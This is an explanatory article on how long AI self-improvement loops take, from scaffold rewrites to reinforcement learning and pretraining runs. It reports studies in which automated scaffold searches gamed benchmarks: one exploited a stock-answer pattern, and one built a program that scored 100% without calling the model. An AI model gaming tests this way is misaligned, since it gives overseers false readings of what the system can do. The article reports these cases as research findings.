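# Cycle times of AI self-improvement, from scaffold changes to new pretraining runs

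## How AI systems are improved, and what a cycle time is

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help with the next round. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that outdid people at all such work could design a still better machine. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report, found that the leading AI companies already use their best models to help build better ones, with much of the benefit so far in coding and engineering. The workshop brought together researchers from those companies, policy experts and forecasters.

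How quickly AI systems can be improved depends on how long each round of changes takes. An engineer can rewrite a model's instructions in an afternoon, while training a new model from scratch takes months.

### The parts that can change

A working AI system consists of a model and the software around it, called a scaffold or, by many engineers, a harness. The model is a neural network, and its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, store what it has learned. The scaffold is made up of the prompts that tell the model what to do, tools such as a search engine or a command line, a memory, and control code that determines when to run the model again and what to do with its output. Engineers can edit a scaffold like any other program, but to change the weights they normally have to train the model, which is done in stages.

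Pretraining is the first stage and usually the longest. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text and code. This produces a base model, which has most of the finished system's knowledge but is not yet good at following instructions. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The training software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout this process, and each later stage starts from a checkpoint saved during the previous one.

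The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives the relative sizes of the training stages for an open model with 375 billion weights. Pretraining covered 15.1 trillion tokens and mid-training about 1.9 trillion. In post-training, the team used reinforcement learning to produce five specialist models, in fields such as search and scientific reasoning, then merged their weights into a single model. The merge took a few minutes. The team then tested the merged model and fine-tuned it a last time to address the remaining gaps. During the pretraining run of 450,000 steps, the software saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps so that the team could return to a recent one when something went wrong.

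A lab can improve a system by repeating post-training on an old base model or by putting an old model into a new scaffold. But a new base model needs its own post-training, and probably some adjustment of the scaffold, before it is of much use to a researcher, so the slow pretraining cycle includes the faster ones.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually full timings for a model of 32 billion weights built at the Allen Institute for AI. About 56 days passed from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. The main pretraining run took about 44 days, mid-training took a day and a half, and a further stage that taught the model to handle long documents took about one day. Post-training took nine days, including about five for the final reinforcement learning runs. After the release, the team continued its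 best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the result as Olmo 3.1, a new version that used the same base model.

### The loop and its length

In an improvement loop, people or AI systems repeatedly propose a change to an AI system, make it, test it, and keep or drop it. The changed system then helps with the next round. The loop's cycle time is the wall-clock time, or elapsed calendar time, from the start of work on a change until the changed system is doing research. Ten thousand chips running for one hour use as many chip-hours as one chip running for ten thousand hours, but the single chip takes more than a year.

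Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls almost the same idea "generation time". The term comes from the study of populations and epidemics, where it means the average time between a birth or infection and the births or infections it leads to. The paper describes this quantity as neglected and suggests that governments might require leading labs to report theirs, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

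A published run length is a lower limit on the cycle time, because it leaves out work done before the run and between its stages. The 56 days for Olmo 3 cover only the time spent applying a recipe that the team had already worked out on models of 7 billion weights or fewer. The K2 Team's chart of training times leaves out the gaps between stages, when people were preparing data, running trials or waiting for a place on the cluster.

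A cycle ends when the lab's own staff begin to use the new model, which Toner and colleagues found often happens before the public release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its Claude models in its own work, includes a chart of programmers' output that marks internal access to the model Mythos Preview separately from its release.

### Delay, release rate and gain

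When people discuss the "pace" of AI progress, they often conflate three quantities: the delay before a change takes effect, the rate at which new versions appear, and how much each version improves on the last.

Suppose a lab's training runs take 90 days and it starts a new one every 30 days. The runs that begin on days 0, 30 and 60 finish on days 90, 120 and 150, and from then on a new model arrives every month. Each run still takes 90 days, even though the cycle looks monthly to a customer. Three runs are always under way, so each has only a third of the lab's training chips.

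An idea that is ready on day 31 has just missed one run, so it waits for the next on day 60 and reaches a working model on day 150, 119 days after it was ready. Feedback from one model to the next is also slow. The model that appears on day 90 can help plan the run that starts that day, but the result of that run doesn't appear until day 180. Over a year the lab releases about twelve models, but a chain in which each model helped design its successor has only four links. If each model is 1.5 times as productive at research as the one that helped design it, four links multiply research productivity by about 5. Mistakenly counting each monthly release as a full cycle would mean multiplying by 1.5 twelve times, which gives about 130.

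In practice, some changes need not wait for a new run. The K2 Team altered its mixture of training data partway through pretraining, at step 210,000, and continued from the same weights. The delay can also be shorter than the interval between releases. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) put the training of a leading model at about three months and the gap between such releases at one to two years. Training was then the smaller part of that gap, and labs could keep improving their methods during a run.

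A common summary of pace, the doubling time, hides the distinction. If T is the cycle time, and A₀ and A₁ are some measure of capability before and after one cycle, the doubling time is

D = T / log₂(A₁ / A₀).

Forethought points out that a loop that doubles capability in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two seconds. For the imaginary lab, a gain of 50% every 90 days gives a doubling time of about 154 days. An observer who saw only the monthly releases, each about 14% better than the last, would calculate the same doubling time, but could not tell from it whether a new idea takes one month or three to reach a working model.

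### Three meanings of self-improvement

The phrase "self-improvement" also needs taking apart, because it covers achievements of very different weight.

Sometimes an AI system improves a program but not itself. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Later models are much better at the task, but doing it does not change Claude. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) puts FunSearch and AlphaEvolve in this class. Both generate programs, score them and keep the good ones, using a loop that stays fixed.

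An AI system improves itself when it makes a lasting change to itself. Correcting an answer within one session does not count, and *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes this local revision from changes that carry over into later work. The survey's examples of systems that make lasting changes include SICA, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests modifications to itself and keeps an archive of variants to build on. Such a system may become much better at its tasks without getting better at finding its next improvement.

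Gains compound only when one improvement makes the next one easier. This is what "recursive self-improvement" originally meant. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2007, which defined it as expanding the capacity to improve, not just performing better at tasks.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) shows how one might test for recursive self-improvement. The paper distinguishes a system that acts better, a training procedure that teaches better, and an improver that gets better at improving itself. To test for the third, an experimenter has the updated improver revise itself twice on the same budget, once with the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs and once with that knowledge frozen. The revision has to do better with the knowledge than without it, and the new improver also has to beat the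 one it came from.

Passing that test would still not guarantee acceleration, since research problems tend to get harder as the easy ones are solved. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) states that, for progress to accelerate, a gain in research ability must add enough further research productivity to outweigh this growing difficulty. The paper expresses the balance as a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use to judge whether an outbreak will grow.

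Public evidence shows that AI systems can make lasting improvements to themselves, but not that these improvements compound. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, reports that the automated research system AIDE² ran unattended for eight days and kept seven successive improved versions, a little under one a day. The improvements carried over to tasks the system had not seen. Nobody has shown that the later versions were better at producing further improvements.

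People, AI agents, automated tests and computers can together form a loop in which improvements compound, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, so long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. This does not require a single program that rewrites its own code, so improving a separate program can contribute indirectly. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of AlphaEvolve, which achieved a 23% speedup in a kernel (a low-level routine for AI chips) that Google uses to train its Gemini models. The saving on a whole training run must be smaller, because the kernel does only part of the work, but the next model benefits from it.

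Companies disagree on how much of the loop AI must run before the term applies. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported that some labs count any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others require full autonomy. Anthropic requires an AI system to design and develop its own successor without human help, and says "we are not there yet". Forethought includes cases where people still do nearly all the work. The broader usage is more practical for questions about time, because a loop with people in it also has a cycle time.

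### The loops side by side

The durations in the last column are training times only, so the full cycles behind them were longer.

| What changes | What has to happen before the changed system does research | Cycle time | Measured or estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Edit prompts or code, then test | Hours to days; seconds for the edit alone | Forethought puts the shortest scaffold loops at seconds |
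| Post-trained weights | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on an existing base model, then tests | Days to weeks | Olmo 3: about 9 days; *K2-Horizon*: 13.3 days |
| Mid-trained weights | Mid-training, then post-training again | Weeks | Olmo 3: about 11 or 12 days in all |
| Base model | Pretraining and every later stage | Months | Olmo 3: about 56 days; leading models in early 2025: about 3 months |
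| Chip-making technology | New machines, new factories, new chips, then training on them | Decades | A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips |

A one-day improvement loop can repeat 90 times during a single 90-day training run. If every repetition kept yielding gains, the length of the training run would hardly matter. Forethought's 2026 paper argues that the gains from redesigning a scaffold probably saturate while the model inside stays the same, because the scaffold is a tiny part of what makes an AI system good at research. Forethought's 2025 note on retraining is more open to the possibility that post-training, together with cheaper ways of running models, could sustain very fast progress without any training from scratch. The two differ on whether the fast loops in the table soon stop yielding gains, which would leave the training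 run to set the pace.

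## Changing the scaffold: cycles of hours and days

A scaffold is ordinary source code, which language models are good at writing. A coding agent (a model whose scaffold lets it read, edit and run files) can therefore work on its own scaffold much as it would on any other program.

The idea of a program that rewrites itself predates language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s, would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. Nobody can supply such proofs for a practical AI system, because even a tool that looks useful may lead the model using it to make mistakes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with an experiment that makes the change and then measures how many programming tasks the new agent can solve.

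### One round of the search

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one deliberately simple agent, which has a tool that runs shell commands and another that views or overwrites whole files. In the main experiment, the model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the test tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each round has five steps.

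1. The control program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and a large number of working offspring lowers it, but the chance never falls to zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the test tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives that proposal as a programming task and writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
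4. The new agent attempts 10 test tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to a total of 200.
5. The control program adds every working agent to the archive, including those that scored worse than their parents, and discards the rest.

Only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code. Keeping mediocre agents was useful, because the best agent of the run descended from two versions that had scored below their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the newest working agent, the best score was 23.0%, against 50.0% for the full system. Always building on the top scorer gave 39.7%. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how promising its descendants are.

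AIDE², from the start-up Weco AI, applies the method to an agent that does machine learning research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets some code and a fixed dollar budget, and tries one version after another to raise a score. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's program. AIDE² grades each rewrite by the average score of the research agent's submitted solutions on data that agent never saw. The unseen data makes it harder for a rewrite to win by exploiting the visible score, and the fixed budget stops it from winning by spending more. The outer loop always edits the best version so far, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents by lottery.

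### Where the hours go

The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds on SWE-bench ran two at a time and took about two weeks, so each round took roughly eight hours. Most of a round's work is testing. Each test task is a separate session in which the agent has to explore an unfamiliar codebase, edit it and check the result, and a promising agent attempts 60 or 200 tasks.

AIDE²'s eight-day run produced 99 proposals, about one every two hours including tests, and kept seven. The wait between accepted versions ranged from 4 to 22 rounds, or about eight hours to nearly two days at the average rate. Srikanth and colleagues say that evaluating a candidate cost far more than proposing it, so they used an expensive model, Claude Opus 4.7, to write the proposals and a cheap one, Gemini 3 Flash, inside the agents under test.

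If testing takes most of the time, leaving it out could shorten the cycle. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ELITE that does this. In each of ten rounds, a model proposes seven changes, and the agent makes each one in a separate copy of the same parent. Simple automatic checks remove copies that don't run or that break the rules. The model then reads the surviving code, decides which ideas fit together, and writes them into one new agent, which must pass slightly stricter checks. In one round, the new agent combined one copy's ability to report failed commands with another's ability to read very long outputs without timing out.

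Ren and colleagues ran ELITE and its two predecessors on the same server, with the same starting agent and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The predecessors used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software repairs, to choose between agents. ELITE received no results from those tasks until the search was over. During the search, none of the three used SWE-bench Verified or Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages.

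| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task tests during search | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

The hours are an imperfect measure of the resources testing uses, because the three systems ran different numbers of jobs in parallel and stopped under different rules, and the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote only one change at a time. Token counts don't depend on how many jobs run in parallel, and they differ more than the hours do, at about 2.9 billion for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 80 million for ELITE.

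The tests also improved the agents less than the SWE-bench Pro scores suggest. The two systems that selected agents on those tasks had nearly unchanged scores on the other benchmarks, with some slight declines. Ren and colleagues also tried a version of ELITE that tested its seven copies each round and kept the best. It reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but did worse than ordinary ELITE on both of the other benchmarks. This was a single run, but it also suggests that some of the gains from selection were specific to the benchmark.

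Some checking is still necessary. In one run, six of the first seven copies solved between 77% and 83% of the tasks, and the other solved 3.3%. When Ren and colleagues switched off the automatic checks, the average score on the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

### What the agents changed

Most of the discoveries would be familiar to a software engineer. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents learned to view part of a file and replace a single passage, whereas the first agent had to rewrite the whole file. They also began to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. A separate run raised the score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. On the 50 tasks used during that search, the score had risen from 14.0% to 38.0%, so the small sample overstated the winning agent's improvement.

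AIDE²'s grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749. Two further runs also made progress but kept only two and four rewrites. The first version always refined its best solution so far and put its entire history into every prompt. The last version alternated between five styles of solution and read a short summary instead, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a run. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget paid for more attempts. One added rule, meant to avoid choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, never changed a choice when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it.

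They also tested the final agent on four benchmarks not used in the search. It clearly beat the production agent on programming-contest problems and a weather-forecasting task. On two machine learning benchmarks, its lead was about the size of the measurement error.

Scaffold improvements sometimes carry over to a new model. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of the tasks in the scaffold evolved on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% in the original scaffold. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot added only about one percentage point for each of the two other models they tried. On the contest problems, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash in AIDE²'s final scaffold beat Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, in the original scaffold. On a machine learning benchmark, the new scaffold made no measurable difference to Fable 5's performance.

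### Better at tasks, or better at improving agents?

All three systems got better at their tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers the best evidence that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with the original agent doing all the rewriting, so the rewritten agents could improve but the rewriter could not. The best score on SWE-bench was 39.0%, compared with 50.0% when each agent rewrote itself. On the Polyglot sample, it was 28.0%, compared with 38.0%. Self-rewriting agents also produced working new agents more often, 51.3% of the time compared with 32.5%.

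So the evolved agents seem to have been better improvers. But 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench came without any change to the improver, and the comparison does not show that later rounds went faster than earlier ones. The agents also had no control over the archive or the rule for choosing parents, which people wrote and kept fixed.

In AIDE²'s eight-day run, Weco's production agent wrote all 99 proposals. Each accepted version became the code that the production agent edited next, but did none of the rewriting itself. Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test. They had the best agent from the first half of the run drive the outer loop for 50 rounds, three times over, and gave the production agent the same job. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the production agent.

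The evolved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 rounds, while the production agent needed about 40. If that difference is real, the evolved agent would make the same progress in less than two days instead of more than three. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs and the runs varied widely, and they say more runs would be prohibitively expensive. Huxiu reports that Weco ranks such systems on a four-step scale and claims only the second step for AIDE², which means that self-improvement is more cost-effective than human engineering. The third step requires the improved agent to be a better improver.

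For ELITE there are only task scores, which don't show whether the agent got better at improving itself. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined round by round, the first accepted change raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more accepted changes added a total of 5 points, and two of them made the agent worse. If the agent had been getting better at improving itself, the later changes might have added more, though there were also fewer unsolved tasks left. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) notes that a fixed test can also limit gains, because improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything the test can distinguish.

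### AlphaEvolve: searching for a better program

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) runs nearly the same loop on programs other than itself. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores candidates, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. A language model then modifies some of the better programs, and AlphaEvolve compiles and scores the results and adds the best correct ones to its database. It also keeps the programs varied, for instance by letting separate groups evolve in parallel, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

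The method works wherever a computer can score the answer. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) used it to find new mathematical constructions. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists applications to data-centre scheduling, chip circuits and the matrix-multiplication routines that take up much of an AI chip's time.

Finding these programs doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at searching, but some of them help to train the models it runs on. The 23% kernel speedup shortened Gemini's whole training run by about 1%, according to Huxiu. That would save a little under a day on a 90-day run. AlphaEvolve's search improves only when Google has trained a better Gemini and put it into AlphaEvolve, so this cycle takes as long as a training run, however quickly AlphaEvolve found the speedup.

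## Whether scaffold gains run out on a fixed model

An improvement loop is saturated when further rounds yield little because it has run out of useful changes to make. A scaffold loop would reach this point once good prompts, tools and control code were in place and the remaining failures came from the model. ELITE's scores roughly fit this pattern, since its first accepted change brought most of the gain.

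The effect of saturation depends on how fast the gains shrink. Suppose a lab improves its scaffold every day, and each change makes the agent 1% more productive. After 120 days the agent is 1.01¹²⁰, or about 3.3, times as productive. If instead each day's gain is 3% smaller than the last (1%, then 0.97%, then 0.94%), the gains add up to 1%/0.03, or about 33%, and even with compounding the agent never becomes more than about 1.4 times as productive. Half of that gain comes in the first 23 days. A single retraining that doubles productivity would add more than these shrinking gains, even if it took all 120 days.

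If the first gain is g and each gain is smaller than the last by a fraction s, performance cannot exceed e^(g/s) times its starting level. If the scaffold loop starts by gaining 1% a day, it can double performance only if its gains shrink by less than about 1.4% a day. The published scaffold runs last days or weeks and keep few changes, so they allow only a rough estimate of s.

### Misleading scores

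A flat score may mean only that the benchmark leaves little room for improvement. In *MemoHarness* (2026), an automated scaffold search raised the score on a finance benchmark from 42.5% to a peak of 65.0% in eight or nine rounds. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems most of which the model could already solve, the score fluctuated within a range of about four points.

Progress can also be too small for the test to detect. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an unchanged agent's score varied on a travel-planning benchmark. Averaging four runs of each version could not reliably distinguish versions whose scores differed by less than 0.035. A 1% improvement raises a score of 0.30 by only 0.003. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so confirming that improvement would take more than 500 runs of each version.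 In a loop that makes 1% changes daily, four runs per test would not be enough to identify which changes to keep.

Overfitting has the opposite effect, because the score keeps rising after real progress has stopped. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined 21 cases in which an automated search had significantly raised a score. They switched off the parts of each new scaffold that exploited quirks of the benchmark, and gave the old scaffold as much computation as the new one. On average, exploiting quirks accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, which leaves at most 32% for improvements that might carry over to other work.

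Some of the quirks were obvious. In a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, the same stock sentence was the right answer to 21 of the 35 questions used in the search, and all three search methods found this pattern. On a simulated household benchmark, the scaffold for a very small model became a 503-line program that scored 100% without ever calling the model. SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports, left less room for such tricks, and most of the gains there remained after both corrections. But two of the five improved scaffolds did worse than the originals on bugs not used in the search.

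Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran a search on 45 command-line tasks and tested the result on 34 others. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the search.

### Bounded and expanding loops

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue from four premises that a model with frozen weights can keep improving for longer than people expect.

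1. Quality has a maximum. If every round adds something and the total cannot pass the maximum, the gains must shrink toward zero.
2. The maximum depends on which changes the agent can reach. Steady gains are possible only while that set keeps growing.
3. Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set without any change to the weights. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, keep it, and from then on check patches that it could not check before.
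4. For any given weights there is still a final ceiling, which no scaffold that the model can build will pass.

A loop that only resamples a fixed model, by asking again and keeping the best answer, can therefore improve only up to a limit. A loop that rewrites its tools or its way of dividing up tasks may level off at a different point, but it will level off eventually. A proof checker has verified the algebra, but the third and fourth premises are assumptions.

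The paper's data mostly concern the bounded case. A coding agent had four rounds to fix each of 55 real bugs, using one of two Claude models and one of three kinds of feedback on its previous attempt. A task counted as solved if the agent's fix passed at least 60% of the task's tests. Claude Sonnet solved 85–89% of the tasks, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 44–49%. The choice of model explained about half the variance in the results (partial η² = 0.497). Feedback made no detectable difference, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. Every agent had the same tools, so the result does not show that the model matters more than the scaffold.

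Sonnet's average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029, as the first premise predicts. But a solved task cannot improve further, so the same decline would appear if the easy tasks ran out. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company and found that the amount of code changed usually fell from one commit to the next. Human programmers showed a similar decline before AI tools existed.

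The first premise holds for any test scored as a percentage, regardless of the agent, but less clearly for research productivity, which has no obvious maximum.

The third premise has some support. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest estimating what an agent can reach by its coverage, the share of tasks it solves at least once in many attempts. They propose measuring coverage for one model in increasingly rich scaffolds, but did not run the experiment. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison between original and optimised scaffolds. On the hard tasks in AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, optimising the scaffold raised coverage over 128 attempts from 82.5% to 88.9–92.1%. On hard questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents, coverage was 70.7% before optimisation and 70.7–73.2% after.

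A better scaffold can let an agent find information it previously missed. On one HotpotQA question, the original scaffold used the question itself as its second search query and never found the document it needed in 128 attempts. The new scaffold instead searched for a name that had turned up in the first search, and answered correctly 122 times. When the task was to classify a fixed text, searching could not add information. On LawBench, a set of legal cases, Kim and colleagues raised first-attempt accuracy by 25 percentage points but coverage over 64 attempts by only 3.

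The largest gains came from unfamiliar games. Wang and colleagues gave agents 2,000 actions in each of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules a player has to discover. With a fixed scaffold, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 on a scale that compares its efficiency with a human's. It averaged 59.3 when it could rewrite its memory, and 77.5 when it could also write its own skills and tools. This is good evidence that a fixed model can improve its performance by changing its scaffold, at least within a single game. Because the agents adapted to each game separately, the results do not show that one scaffold keeps getting better at everything.

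The fourth premise depends on who writes the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the household program that never called the small model, so the small model's weights didn't limit the score. When a lab's best model writes its own scaffold, no stronger model contributes, so a limit is more plausible. None of these experiments shows how high that limit is.

### Plateaus caused by stale measurement

A loop may also stall because its test results no longer show what to fix. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes an agent that improves a model by finding a weakness, producing training examples for it, fine-tuning the model and testing again. This is a post-training loop because it changes the weights, but scaffold loops also use test results to guide the next change.

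When progress stalls, the agent changes what it looks at. It first breaks the overall score down by type of failure, then also looks at harder versions of the task, and then at related tasks. The target benchmark stays the same. Across eight benchmarks, with a separate run for each, the average score reached 73.7, compared with 66.4 when the agent looked only at the target score and had the same starting data and a comparable amount of added data.

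In one stalled run, the breakdown showed that 31% of answers were cut off for running too long. The agent traced this to new training examples that, unlike the original ones, lacked written-out reasoning. Adding the reasoning reduced the share to 8%, and scores on two reading benchmarks rose from 87.2 to 90.3 and from 66 to 69. The model had not reached its limit at 87.2, but the overall score alone did not show this.

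Tian and colleagues suspected the same problem in their scaffold loop. The summaries that guided it covered blocked tool calls and missed checkpoints in detail but left out which requirements the finished travel plans had failed. When they added this information for one model, Gemma 4 12B, they found no measurable gain.

### Scaffolds compared with more training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for such gains before automated scaffold search was widespread. The compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training computation it would take to produce an equally good model without the enhancement. If a better prompt lets a model match one trained with five times as much computation, the gain is 5. The paper estimates these gains from published results, often as lower bounds.

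| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| LATS, a coding agent | Over 10 on one coding benchmark | About 80 times |
| Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | Unchanged |
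| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |

Fine-tuning, when an enhancement needed it, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The gains were often specific to one kind of task, and Davidson and colleagues did not know how large the combined gain from several enhancements would be, or how the gains would change as models grew. These figures therefore cannot show when further scaffold work stops producing gains.

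Kim and colleagues' comparison of scaffolds with larger models suggests that a single exchange rate between scaffold gains and model size can mislead. On LawBench, a model with 20 billion weights in an optimised scaffold beat a 120-billion-weight model in the basic scaffold by 16 percentage points on the first attempt. With 11 attempts the larger model was ahead, and with 64 it solved 60% of the cases and the smaller one 56%. On hard HotpotQA questions, none of the 40 scaffolds from one search brought an 8-billion-weight model level with a 32-billion-weight one. A new search that concentrated on hard questions almost closed the gap on the first attempt but didn't change coverage, the share of questions solved at least once in many attempts.

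### When the model changes

Suppose each retraining doubles performance, and scaffold work on each new model then multiplies it by 1.4. If all the scaffold gains carry over to later models, performance grows by a factor of 2.8 per generation. If each new model makes the old scaffold work redundant, performance only doubles per generation, staying at 1.4 times what it would be without scaffold work.

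Strong models often gain less from better scaffolds. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, found that evolved scaffolds added 19.3 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified for the mid-strength Qwen3-235B but only 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, which already solved 74% of the tasks. The weakest model, Qwen3-32B, gained only 4.4 points. On another benchmark, it opened its scaffold's written instructions in only a quarter of its attempts. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) tests reasoning over long inputs, and its best scaffold added 38.5 points for Qwen3.8-27B and 8 for GPT-5.6-sol. GPT-5.6-sol still failed 32% of the tasks, so a shortage of unsolved tasks does not explain its small gain.

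There are exceptions. The scaffold that the Sage-Evolve agent developed also helped when agents used it to post-train other models. It raised the average result from 30.3 to 37.2 with GLM-5.2 as the agent, and from 35.7 to 42.3 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) found that, among very small models, the leading scaffold's advantage over its best rival narrowed as the models grew, while the gap between the best and worst scaffolds stayed about the same.

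Whether a scaffold's gains last probably depends on what the scaffold does. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) suggests that detailed instructions and other aids for a weak model become unnecessary, while parts that divide the work or manage a task too long for the model's input remain useful.

A lab can also deliberately train a scaffold's gains into the model by fine-tuning it on the agent's runs with that scaffold. Tian and colleagues raised a 9-billion-weight model's score on new travel-planning tasks from 0.32 to 0.44 by evolving its scaffold, then fine-tuned the model on 98 of its best runs. The fine-tuned model scored 0.45 with the original scaffold, and restoring the evolved scaffold made no difference. On a web-browsing benchmark, most of the scaffold's gain came from showing the model the two most recent pages instead of one, and fine-tuning did not reproduce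 that gain.

Fine-tuning also reduced a type of failure that the scaffold loop had not fixed. Scaffold changes reduced the number of runs in which the agent repeated itself or used up its steps, but about a quarter of runs still ended in a poor plan with no visible procedural cause. Fine-tuning cut that share from 28% to 5% on the new tasks.

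## Reinforcement learning on a fixed base model: cycles of days and weeks

Fine-tuning a model on its own best attempts teaches it to do reliably what it already does sometimes. Reinforcement learning repeats that step hundreds or thousands of times, and after each repetition the updated model produces the next set of attempts. A lab can run this loop for days or weeks on a base model it finished months earlier.

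### One round

R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a well-documented example. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes its training. DeepSeek started from its base model V3 and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and science whose answers a program could check. Each round had four steps.

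1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 questions, or 8,192 answers in all.
2. A program scored every answer, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests.
3. The training software subtracted the average score for that question from each answer's score and divided by the standard deviation. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and 4 of the 16 are correct, the correct answers get about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6.
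4. The software adjusted the weights to make the tokens in the above-average answers more likely and those in the below-average answers less likely. It did so in 16 small steps, and the new weights then wrote the next 8,192 answers.

The run took 198 hours and had 10,400 of these small steps, or 650 rounds, so each round lasted about 18 minutes. Over the run, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

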